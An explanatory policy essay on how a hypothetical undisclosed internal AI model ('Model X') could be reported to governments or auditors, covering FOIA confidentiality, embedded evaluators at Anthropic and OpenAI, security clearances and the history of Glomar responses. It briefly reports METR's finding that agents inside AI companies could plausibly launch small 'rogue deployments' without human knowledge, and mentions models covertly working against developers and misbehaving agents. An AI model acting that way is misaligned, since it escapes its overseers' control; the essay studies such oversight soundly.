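| Delaney and Acharya, in AI Frontiers | The federal government, with CAISI running tests | Information on capabilities, internal use and security plans | Not specified | Standards that get stricter as models improve |
| Guide by Maheshwari and colleagues | State and EU regulators | A safety case, with a confidential annex on insider threats | Within 14 days of a significant change, otherwise quarterly | Only what existing laws provide |
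| August blueprint of Americans for Responsible Innovation | A federal regulator | Figures on automated research and human review | Quarterly, and within four business days of a material change | Inspections, penalties and emergency orders |

### Keeping the reports confidential

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency, so a company's report to an agency can stay secret only if an exemption covers it. The most relevant one, Exemption 4, covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that an agency obtains from outside the government. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner actually and customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Before that ruling, many lower courts had required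 proof that release would cause substantial competitive harm.

Test results for Model X would easily fit this exemption. Whether the model's existence would also fit is slightly less certain. A federal appeals court held in *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. Department of Justice* (2023) that information isn't "commercial" just because releasing it would have commercial consequences. The company would answer that an unreleased model is a product in development, and would probably win.

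Under Exemption 4, an agency must still release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the confidential parts. To withhold the rest, it must foresee that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, which is harder to argue for a model that went on sale two years ago. But the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information without legal authority, and a company can sue to stop an agency from releasing its files. Classified records, which could include the NSA's benchmark results, have a separate exemption.

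Americans for Responsible Innovation relies on these exemptions to protect trade secrets in the filings it proposes. Congress could make the protection more certain by writing confidentiality into the statute that requires the filings. The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold information under such provisions, but a new one has to cite the relevant paragraph of the act.

California's SB 53 exempts summaries of internal-use risk from the state's public records law, whatever they contain. A reporter who asked for one couldn't get even a harmless sentence saying that staff had started using a new model on February 1. Companies can rely on this more easily than on Exemption 4, but it also hides facts that no longer need protection. Neither exemption stops a leak, and the federal act expressly does not authorize agencies to withhold information from Congress.

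Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) notes that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favor confidential disclosure, and argues that this can't create the trust and accountability that public information does. Americans for Responsible Innovation partly accommodates this objection by proposing that companies publish summaries about safety, testing and human oversight, and that the government publish an annual report combining the data from all of them. Someone who read both might learn that AI was doing more of the industry's research, but not that Model X existed.

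### Can agencies judge the reports and protect them?

Agencies may lack the staff to understand what they receive. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raises this problem with an OpenAI proposal that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release. CAISI couldn't block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement's effectiveness would depend on CAISI's staffing.

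Institute for Progress' *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* recommends a CAISI budget of at least $84 million a year. AI Frontiers puts the cost of a leading training run at nearly $1 billion, more than ten times as much, so money is probably not the main obstacle. Hiring people whom AI companies also want may be harder. Americans for Responsible Innovation suggests using the special pay and hiring rules of a national laboratory. It would also eventually let accredited private firms do some of the examining, because it doubts that the government could keep up with the volume alone. A simple notice would also require less government capacity than a full evaluation, since an official can record that Model X has been running since February 1 and ask who has tested it without needing a laboratory.

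Government files can also be stolen. Russian intelligence got into systems at the Treasury and the Commerce Department in the SolarWinds attack of 2020, and in 2023 hackers linked to China read emails belonging to Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary. Both departments would receive the monthly reports that the America First Policy Institute suggests. In October 2026, the site that published DiMolfetta's article reported that the FBI had removed a contractor after a missed security patch led to a breach.

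Defenders can reply that a thief who stole a report would still have to break into the company to get the model's weights. That is a good answer for a short notice with a code name and a date, but a monthly list of weaknesses at every leading AI company would itself be among the most useful documents a foreign spy could steal. Maheshwari and colleagues would put details of defenses against insiders in a separate confidential annex, and they point out that a misbehaving AI system might also get hold of what companies report. Officials could reduce the danger further by inspecting the most sensitive details at the company and taking no copies.

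### When officials want to keep the secret too

Telling only the government relies on officials to act as a check on the company, but a president may come to want secrecy as much as the company does. The America First Policy Institute itself calls hacking capabilities at the level of Mythos 5 "must-haves" for national security agencies. If the NSA started using Model X against foreign networks, it would have a reason to keep the model hidden, and perhaps to accept risks an outsider wouldn't.

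The current administration has already been secretive about its dealings with developers. It reportedly finished its still unpublished framework for frontier models in early August, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that in October it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who was allowed to read it. This shows that the public can be unaware of the rules as well as the models, though it doesn't show that officials are hiding any particular model.

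The August blueprint has some protections against this, including whistleblower laws, court review of emergency orders, and an expiry date nine years after enactment, with a review by Congress's auditors beforehand. Court review would restrain an official who wanted to stop Model X without good reason, but not one who knowingly ignored an alarming report, because there would be no order to review. Reports to several states would help more, since a governor may not share the president's interests. Congress could also demand answers, if enough of its members knew what to ask about.

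Officials might also favor companies they depend on. By June 2026, senior officials had reportedly discussed government stakes in major AI companies, and Sam Altman had suggested that OpenAI could voluntarily give up shares, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. A government that owned part of Model X's developer would lose money if it ordered a delay. The government can also pressure companies. The James Madison Institute warns that if companies need White House approval before release, an administration can extract concessions from them, and Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes a pattern of interventions at individual companies without clear rules.

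A duty to report gives officials less leverage than a power to approve releases, because the company doesn't have to wait for an answer. Uniform deadlines also leave less room for favors. Americans for Responsible Innovation would rotate government examiners between companies and restrict their moves into jobs at the companies they examine. Those rules address the loyalties of individual examiners, but not the conflict of interest that arises when the government owns shares in a developer or relies on its models. Separating the office that judges the reports from the agencies that want to use the models would help with that. The America First Policy Institute's plan combines these roles, because the NSA would help set the benchmarks, receive the model and be among its most likely users.

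## The case for independent auditors inside AI companies

An independent auditor could test Model X, read the company's records about it and publish a judgment of the risk without revealing that the model exists. Supporters of this approach want a few outsiders to see all the relevant information but tell the public only whether the risk is acceptable. Rivals and thieves would learn little, and an auditor, unlike the NSA, would have no use for Model X.

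Suppose auditors start work at the company on February 1. They see the hacking results on day 15 and hear about the successor before staff begin training it on day 70. Every three months they publish a short statement on whether the risk from the company's internal AI is still low.

If auditors publish even a short statement whenever staff get a new model, rivals can infer from its timing that the model exists. Reviewing the whole company on fixed dates avoids this, although a sudden change from "low" to "not low" would still show that something had happened. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) also favors periodic reviews of a whole company, but because METR thinks they are a much more promising way to assess misalignment than checking one model when it goes public.

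### Where the idea comes from

The case for independent auditors builds partly on 2025 work by Stix and colleagues. They studied how other industries handle dangerous biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides, and recommended "targeted transparency" for AI. A company would write a system card before its staff start using a model, and share the model's capabilities, test results and safeguards with selected people. The developer of Model X would have had to finish its system card by February 1.

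Cleared employees and relevant government agencies would receive the information. Two new bodies, an Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board, would supervise how the company uses its models and enforce its safety policies. The company would set up both, so neither would be an independent auditor. Stix and colleagues suggest that governments could offer companies access to energy and better security in return for the information.

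Most of them worked at Apollo Research, an organization that tests whether AI models deceive their developers. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) goes further and calls for embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access like an employee's. It argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. Apollo does this kind of work, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument fits Model X well, which has no finished version during its 100 days.

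*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) calls for outside auditors to verify AI companies' safety and security claims using confidential information. It grades audits on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At AAL-1, auditors examine a system for a limited time with limited access. At AAL-4, they check the company continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company tries to deceive them.

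These levels affect how likely an audit is to find an undisclosed model. In an AAL-1 audit of its best public model, the developer could leave Model X out. An AAL-4 auditor would look for it, for example by comparing the company's list of models with its other records. Voluntary reviews have been closer to the lower end. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR acknowledged that its practices at the time would not have been robust to a developer trying to game the review.

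### METR's pilot at four companies

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their internal models for the *Frontier Risk Report*. They also told METR how their staff used AI and privately reported incidents in which AI agents had misbehaved. One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing how the company monitors its agents.

METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without human knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively looking for it. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months. Supporters of auditing hope for findings like these, because the public learns about a danger without learning how anyone built the models.

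METR accepts no payment for risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. But companies give it access and free tokens, the units in which they bill for model use. METR relies on donations and refuses them from employees of frontier AI companies.

The *Progress Report* does not explain what the four companies could redact or who could end the pilot. But taking part was voluntary, so each company could decline the next round. METR lists a second exercise that ran from August to October 2026.

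### Anthropic's agreement with METR

METR's terms at Anthropic improved considerably in the fall of 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the earlier terms. They based the review entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any passage. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

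On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff access similar to an employee's. They can use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk-assessment team, and Anthropic supplies equipment and workspace (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). The company cannot veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require some redactions.

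According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company wants evaluators to have information that the public can't. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of training and computing power. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, but it gives METR more access and broader rights to publish than its other evaluators.

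METR's access has already given the public a more accurate picture. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company was less certain in the version it showed METR, where it gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's public statement may well have been true, but a reader could easily have imagined a much smaller speedup.

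METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If METR had published only the word "acceptable", outsiders would not have known about this disagreement.

Outsiders still can't check much of METR's work. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's October assessment, and METR found some of the redactions hard even to describe without revealing secrets. In late November a British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the company would not give the committee the full report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's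 work".

Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Other companies could then copy safety methods that work, and scientists outside the industry, who gain less from faster progress, could help set standards. Published evidence also lets outsiders judge the auditors. If auditors announce only a verdict, outsiders can't tell whether they investigated carefully, and a company can hire a friendly auditor without attracting much notice.

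That argument counts against the simplest version of the proposal, in which the public gets one word about Model X. Auditors could publish more without naming the model, for example by describing their tests and saying which questions they couldn't answer.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators employee-level access, but the pilots it announced on November 16 offer less. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes them as much more restrictive than what Altman promised, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but agrees that the terms fall short, and reports that former OpenAI safety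 researchers found them unacceptable.

The assessors have different jobs. In the table, a checkpoint is a version of a model saved partway through training, and reinforcement learning is training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for doing them well.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it can see | What it will publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research (six people, four months) | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems; researchers who can provide context | Two reports |
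| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Model internals | Findings as the work progresses, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a planned second study covers monitoring | Checkpoints, records of what the model did, and monitoring records from that run | Independent findings, subject to OpenAI's redactions |
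| Transluce (six weeks from early December) | OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, including their raw reasoning; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | A report on released models only |

Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace. Goodfire's position is less clear, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work.

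Transluce can send only staff whom OpenAI approves. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also provides for delays before publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) emphasizes Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable.

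Transluce's published terms do not specify who may end the pilot early. OpenAI hardly needs the power to do so, because the work lasts only six weeks and the company decides whether to grant each request for more access. Transluce will at least publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to OpenAI executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI and Transluce plan to arrange a broader assessment in early 2027.

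### Could these auditors reveal Model X?

An auditor first has to find Model X. This should be easy with employee-like access, because research staff use the model every day. If the company instead chooses which models an auditor may see, it can leave Model X off the list.

METR treats information about nonpublic models as its most sensitive information. Only the researchers directly involved may know about such a model, and they discuss it under an animal name such as "playful-panda" (METR, 2026). New employees practice answering awkward questions. Even confirming that METR does *not* have access to something counts as a slip, because a persistent questioner could work out by elimination what it does have access to. A journalist who asked METR on day 30 whether it was testing Model X would learn nothing. METR's published outline of these rules mentions no exception for regulators.

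If Model X belonged to Anthropic, the company could also remove any mention of it from METR's publications, because it may redact any non-public information. Anthropic doesn't always use this right; it let METR publish the chart of internal models that Brinton used. The public can therefore learn about internal models from an auditor, but only with the company's permission. The right to redact METR's publications doesn't settle whether METR could privately tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a model.

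OpenAI's terms are stricter. Transluce will examine at least one internal-only model but may not publish any results about it. Its announcement revealed that OpenAI has such a model, but not which one it is, how long OpenAI has had it, or what it does. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the foundation's board and not a public authority.

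Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose Model X's developer had the same rule, and an engineer mentioned the model to an auditor over lunch on day 20. The auditor would need separate evidence before publishing the engineer's account, and the company could then ask to redact it. If the company refused to confirm it, the auditor could report the refusal, which might make readers suspicious.

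Under federal law, anyone, including an auditor, who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official solely to report a suspected violation of law is immune from liability under trade-secret law. That wouldn't help much with Model X, because keeping its existence secret isn't in itself illegal. The auditor would have to suspect a violation, such as a false statement in the company's filings to California.

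### What a security clearance would add

All these arrangements rely on private agreements. If an auditor breaks a confidentiality contract, the company can sue for damages or ask a court to stop further disclosure. Stealing trade secrets is also a federal crime, but the main offense requires an intent to economically benefit someone other than the owner. An auditor who warned a newspaper about Model X purely out of alarm might not be guilty of it.

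A government security clearance would add vetting. Investigators check an applicant's finances, foreign contacts and criminal record, and interview people who know the applicant. METR already checks backgrounds and references when it hires, but it can't consult intelligence files to learn whether a foreign service has approached an applicant.

Leaking classified information can mean years in prison, but giving an auditor a clearance does not make Model X classified. Under the executive order on classification, officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. Information about a private company's model would not normally qualify unless the government gained control of it, for instance through a contract. Congress could instead make it a crime for accredited auditors to disclose what they learn, whether or not it is classified.

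The most useful addition to oversight would be a duty to report to a public body. A contract obliges an auditor to keep the company's secrets, so the government might never hear about Model X. An agency that sponsored the auditor's security clearance could require reports about every internal model. The clearance alone would not create that duty, so the agency or Congress would have to impose it. The clearance would also let the auditor discuss classified hacking benchmarks with officials, which METR's uncleared staff presumably can't do.

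Requiring auditors to hold top-secret clearances has considerable drawbacks. A clearance can take more than half a year, so someone who applied when Model X finished training might still be waiting on day 100. Clearances are also generally available only to American citizens, and many AI researchers are foreign nationals, so the requirement would probably exclude many qualified auditors.

Clearances would also give the government control over who audits. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court left clearance decisions largely to the executive branch. If the NSA were using Model X and wanted it hidden, the administration could deny a clearance to an auditor who was likely to object. Cleared auditors would usually need official approval before publishing anything related to classified work.

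A sensible compromise would be to clear one or two members of each team for the classified parts and let everyone else work under contract. Neither clearances nor contracts stop hackers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key for using public models in March 2026, and in May tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a system METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information but called both incidents near-misses. Telling six more people about Model X adds little risk when thousands of employees may already know. But an auditor that works for several companies is a more attractive target because it holds secrets from all of them.

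### Auditors who depend on their host

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is not meaningfully independent, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally count as having a conflict of interest.

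The point about staffing is hard to dispute, since METR's website lists about two dozen technical staff and six of them are to monitor a company with thousands of employees. Access doesn't make up for missing expertise either. According to EconoTimes, Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that evaluators' skills and repeatable tests also matter.

METR's record does not support the stronger suggestion that it tells Anthropic what the company wants to hear. In May, METR (2026) published a finding that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about risks from automated research, and Anthropic prepared changes. METR's doubts about the early-warning threshold followed in November. But in both cases, a company could accept the criticism and carry on. Nobody knows how Anthropic or OpenAI would respond if an embedded evaluator publicly concluded that staff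 should stop using the company's best model.

The main problem is probably that evaluators depend on access, not money, since METR and Transluce don't take payment for this work. An evaluator that loses its place inside a leading company can no longer study the models that make its research valuable, and it knows this when it writes its report. Anthropic itself says evaluators should not depend on a company financially or operationally. METR's use of free tokens for its own research and engineering doesn't fit that principle well.

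### Making auditors mandatory

In September Amodei called on every frontier company to voluntarily accept embedded evaluators, who would check that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and assess its training methods as well as its finished models. In November Amodei proposed putting embedded evaluators into law, as one of five principles for legislation alongside risk assessments, testing and auditing, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. The outside audits that the White House Accord calls for are voluntary, and Illinois will not require annual audits until 2028.

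A legal requirement could stop Model X's developer from dismissing its auditors after a bad report. The requirement would be less effective if the company could still choose the auditors, approve their staff and decide which models they see, as OpenAI does in its pilot with Transluce. A regulator could instead appoint the auditors and pay them from a levy on all large developers. That would make them less dependent on any one company, but it would give officials some of the influence over audits that clearances would also give them.

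The law would also have to specify what auditors may reveal. It could let the developer keep Model X out of the auditors' public reports, but require the auditors to tell a regulator within days that the model exists and when staff started using it. Without that duty, even an auditor required by law could know about Model X for all 100 days and have no right to tell anyone outside the company.

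## When courts let the government refuse to say whether something exists

The argument over Model X depends on whether admitting that the model exists could itself do harm. American courts have dealt with the same question about government secrets since the 1970s. They let a federal agency refuse to say whether it has certain records when either answer would reveal something the law protects, a refusal lawyers call a Glomar response. The rulings don't apply to AI companies, but a legislature that wanted to let developers hide a model's existence, within limits, could borrow a good deal from them.

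### The ship behind the name

A Soviet submarine armed with nuclear missiles sank in the Pacific in March 1968. The Soviets couldn't find the wreck, but the Americans did. *NCND/Glomar* (2024), a guide from the Office of Government Information Services, the federal ombudsman for records requests, describes how the CIA planned to raise the submarine without telling Moscow. The billionaire Howard Hughes announced that one of his companies would build a ship to collect minerals from the ocean floor, but the ship, the Hughes Glomar Explorer, was really meant to salvage the submarine.

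The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many cases against federal agencies, gave a long account of what followed in *Military Audit Project v. Casey* (1981). In 1974 the crew lowered giant claws through about three miles of water and took hold of the wreck, but it broke in two on the way up and they recovered only the forward third. The operation had by then cost $350 million. Burglars then broke into a Hughes office in Los Angeles and opened a safe containing papers about the project. The Los Angeles Times published a garbled version of the story in February 1975. CIA director William Colby persuaded the New York Times, the Washington Post, the three big television networks and others to hold back what they knew, but the columnist Jack Anderson broke the story on March 18.

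President Ford met his advisers the next day. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger wanted to confirm the story, according to Unredacted (2012), a blog that covers declassified documents. The government did not confirm it.

Ford's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, later explained why in a sworn statement. Governments know that other countries spy on them, and can put up with it as long as nobody says so officially. Once a government admits to an operation, the country it spied on has to respond, perhaps strongly. An official admission could therefore do damage that the newspaper reports had not. Much of the later law on leaks is based on this idea.

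### A public explanation first

Harriet Phillippi, a journalist interested in the attempt to suppress the story, used the Freedom of Information Act to ask the CIA for records of its contacts with the news media. The agency replied that it could neither confirm nor deny having any, and that such records, if they existed, would be classified.

The Office of Government Information Services found earlier uses of the phrase by the Boston and Maine Railroad, in 1911 about its future plans, and by Ford representatives, in 1916 about a rumored price cut for the Model T. Unlike those companies, the CIA had a duty to answer. Under the act, an agency normally has to admit that it has the records and justify withholding them under one of nine exemptions. The most important here are Exemption 1, for properly classified information, and Exemption 3, for information that another statute protects.

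In *Phillippi v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1976), the D.C. Circuit treated the CIA's answer about whether records existed as if it were a document, which the agency could withhold only if an exemption covered it. Phillippi accepted that an exemption could cover such an answer in some cases. She objected to the procedure, because the trial judge had ruled for the CIA after reading two sealed affidavits (sworn written statements) without letting her lawyer take part.

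The appeals court agreed with her and set out the steps to follow. The CIA first had to explain its refusal in a public affidavit, in as much detail as possible. Phillippi could then challenge the explanation and question the agency about it. The judge should read secret evidence alone only after that, and only if necessary. The appeals judges accepted that secret affidavits are sometimes unavoidable, since a court reviewing a Glomar response has no documents to inspect. But they saw it as a defect that nobody who wants disclosure can point out flaws in these affidavits. They also found it far from obvious why admitting to contacts with newspapers would reveal the ship's purpose.

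One judge dissented, arguing that the CIA's own statute freed it from having to justify itself at all. Phillippi's victory was only procedural. In June 1981 the same court let the CIA withhold its records about suppressing the story, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Significant New Decisions* (1981).

Judges have not always required much public explanation. In the Military Audit Project's lawsuit over the ship, a trial judge read eight classified affidavits, heard unidentified witnesses in private, and dismissed the case in one sentence, giving his reasons only in private. In 1977 the appeals court said he should have written a public explanation, but it still wouldn't let the plaintiffs see the affidavits.

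A guide from the U.S. Department of Justice adds that a judge may not need to look at secret material if the agency's affidavit is good enough. Showing a court fewer documents makes a leak less likely and easier to trace. An agency doesn't have to search its files before giving a Glomar response, so a judge can uphold a refusal without anyone in the courtroom knowing whether the records exist.

### A claim of harm that did not last

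The Military Audit Project had asked for the ship's contracts in April 1975. By mid-1976 Scowcroft had sworn that naming the agencies involved could severely damage American foreign relations and defense. In June 1977, a few months after President Carter took office, the government announced that it could now admit the CIA's involvement. It later released about 2,000 pages.

By the time the D.C. Circuit decided *Casey* in 1981, the government had given up its Glomar response, and the parties were arguing about the contents of the remaining records. The plaintiffs said the ship's purpose was no longer secret. A Senate committee publication had described the submarine, a National Science Foundation memo had mentioned it, and Colby had told the story in the French edition of his memoirs. The government replied that it had never confirmed the purpose, and that the public might still not know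 the real one.

The court ruled for the government and refused to assume that the CIA had nothing left to hide. The historian M. Todd Bennett (2024) quotes the judges wondering whether the ship had "some still-secret third function". The ship had in fact been trying to raise a submarine, as the newspapers had reported.

### Why agencies refuse even when they have nothing

A Glomar response would be useless if agencies gave it only when they had something to hide. Nathan Gardels, a UCLA student, asked the CIA about its relationships with the eleven University of California campuses. The agency released documents about its open contacts but refused to say whether it had covert ones.

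In *Gardels v. C.I.A.* (1982), the D.C. Circuit accepted that the CIA could do harm by either confirming or denying that it had contacts at a university. If it said yes, foreign intelligence services could look for those contacts and keep their own citizens away from the campus. A no could do harm in combination with the CIA's answers to other requests. The agency had received more than 125 similar requests, covering about 100 institutions, and if it answered no wherever that was true, foreign spies could concentrate on the few universities where it declined to answer. The trial judge in *Gardels v. Central Intelligence Agency* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 1981) had described this as identification "by a process of elimination" and approved the CIA's wish to give every requester the same answer.

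The D.C. Circuit repeated the point in *Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University v. Central Intelligence Agency* (2021), a case that followed the murder of the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018. American intelligence agencies have a duty to warn a person if they learn of a specific threat to that person's life, and the Committee to Protect Journalists asked four agencies for their records about warning Khashoggi. An agency that admitted having such records would show that it had been able to learn of the plot in advance, and one that denied having them would reveal a gap in its intelligence. The judges said agencies "cannot pick and choose". If agencies confirmed records when they had them and refused to answer when they didn't, people would soon learn that a refusal meant there were no records.

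### What ends the right to refuse

Jorge Eliécer Gaitán, a Colombian politician, was assassinated in Bogotá in April 1948. Riots followed, and Congress wanted to know why the CIA hadn't predicted them. The agency's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told a hearing that the CIA had predicted them, and read aloud from dispatches that mentioned Gaitán. Half a century later, the researcher Paul Wolf asked for the CIA's records on Gaitán, and the agency refused to say whether it had any.

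The D.C. Circuit's *Wolf v. Central Intelligence Agency* (2007) set out when an official acknowledgment defeats a Glomar response. An earlier disclosure counts if it matches what the requester wants, is at least as specific, and is official and documented. Public speculation doesn't count, however widespread. Hillenkoetter's testimony met the standard, but only for the dispatches he had read from. The CIA could still refuse to say whether it had anything else on Gaitán, almost 59 years after his death. It could also argue that the contents of the dispatches were exempt from disclosure.

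The judges require a close match between the information requested and what has already been disclosed. They cited an earlier case in which testimony about a CIA station in the 1960s did not oblige the agency to release information about the same station in the 1950s.

Courts are equally strict about who is speaking. In the Khashoggi case, a State Department spokesman had said that the United States had no advance knowledge of the journalist's disappearance. The D.C. Circuit held that his statement could not bind the intelligence agencies, because outsiders may doubt what one agency says about another until that agency confirms it. But a superior can speak for a subordinate. One part of a department can bind another, and the president can bind every agency.

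For the same reason, a leak doesn't end the government's right to refuse. A leaked document may be forged, incomplete or out of date, and a foreign government that reads it still has to guess whether it is accurate. The court has also refused to treat statements by journalists, members of Congress, former employees and foreign governments as official acknowledgments.

### Google and the NSA

The case closest to Model X's situation involves a company, Google. In January 2010 Google disclosed a cyberattack aimed mainly at the email accounts of Chinese human rights activists. It said it was working with the US authorities, and newspapers reported that it had contacted the NSA. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) asked the NSA for its communications with Google about security. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny that it had any.

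In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Agency* (2012), the D.C. Circuit let the NSA refuse to say whether it had records of a relationship with a private company. The NSA's statute protects any information about its activities, and the judges held that such a relationship is an activity, whichever side initiated contact. The NSA didn't have to show that an answer would damage national security, because Congress had already decided that disclosing its activities could be harmful. The judges added that companies might hesitate to contact the agency if a records request could make the contact public. EPIC (2012) complained that it had lost even though the national media had widely reported the collaboration.

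The ruling let the NSA stay silent, but Google remained free to publish its side of the correspondence. For Model X, the ruling matters most if the developer tells officials about the model but not the public. If the developer gave the NSA access on day 15 and a reporter then requested the agency's records about the model, the NSA could almost certainly refuse to say whether it had any. The Commerce Department, which houses the government's AI testing center, has no comparably broad statute. To refuse, it would probably have to show that Model X's existence was classified or was confidential commercial information.

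### The drone case

The CIA eventually lost a case in which it had applied the doctrine too broadly. In January 2010, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked it for records about the use of drones to kill particular people. The agency refused to say whether it had any, arguing that an answer would show whether it was involved in drone strikes or at least interested in them.

By the time of the appeal, President Obama had discussed the drone strikes in an online video forum, and his counterterrorism adviser John Brennan had defended them in a speech. As CIA director, Leon Panetta had told an audience that strikes in Pakistan were very precise. In *American Civil Liberties Union v. Central Intelligence Agency* (2013), the D.C. Circuit found it neither logical nor plausible that the CIA had no interest in drones, or that Panetta had described their precision when his agency had no documents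 on the subject. The court refused to endorse "a fiction of deniability that no reasonable person would regard as plausible".

Nobody had said that the CIA held records about drones, so this ruling went a little further than *Wolf*. Official statements can make it absurd to keep refusing to confirm or deny a secret even when they don't exactly match it.

The ACLU gained little from winning, because the CIA now had to admit that it had records but could still argue that their contents were exempt. In an August 2013 brief, the CIA (2013) defended what it called a "no number, no list" response, admitting that it had records but declining to count or describe them. The judges had said that such a response needs unusual circumstances and a particularly persuasive affidavit.

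### The test, step by step

Put together, the rulings give a judge three things to decide:

1. **Does a legal exemption cover the fact of existence?** It isn't enough for the contents of the records to be secret. A yes or a no must itself reveal something that the exemption protects.
2. **Is the claimed harm logical or plausible?** The agency has to explain it in reasonable detail. Judges give its explanation substantial weight in national security cases, unless other evidence seriously undermines it or the agency is acting in bad faith.
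3. **Has the agency already acknowledged the fact?** The requester has to point to an official statement, by the agency or its superior, that is specific enough to settle whether the records exist.

If the agency loses at any of these steps, it must say whether it has the records, but it may still withhold their contents.

The agency can also refuse to answer for only some of its files. The Office of Government Information Services describes agencies that release what they find in unclassified files but refuse to say whether their classified files hold anything more.

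### Do judges defer too readily?

Civil liberties groups think the test is too easy for agencies to pass. EPIC (2011) called the Glomar response a "controversial legal doctrine" that lets agencies conceal the existence of records the public might otherwise see. The ACLU of the District of Columbia considers it open to abuse and says the CIA is using it more and more.

The ACLU's Washington office took up this argument for James Connell, a lawyer for a detainee at Guantánamo Bay. In 2014 a Senate committee had reported that fourteen detainees remained under the CIA's "operational control" after their transfer to the military base there. Connell asked the CIA for records about that control. The agency released partly redacted versions of two documents that the committee had cited, withheld a third, and refused to say whether it had any others.

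The ACLU of the District of Columbia (2024) argued in its brief that a judge deciding whether a refusal is plausible should weigh all the relevant evidence, even if none of it is an official acknowledgment. A Senate report based on the CIA's own files is better evidence than a rumor. Another federal appeals court, the Second Circuit in New York, had moved in this direction in *Florez v. CIA* (2016), when it treated FBI disclosures as relevant to the CIA's Glomar response.

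In *Connell v. Central Intelligence Agency* (2024), the D.C. Circuit rejected the argument. The court reasoned that if a judge could use outsiders' statements to find a refusal implausible, the rule that only the agency can acknowledge its own secrets would mean very little. Judge Douglas Ginsburg, who agreed with the ruling, added that releasing more information can do harm even when some of it is already public, and that the law leaves it to intelligence officials to assess that harm.

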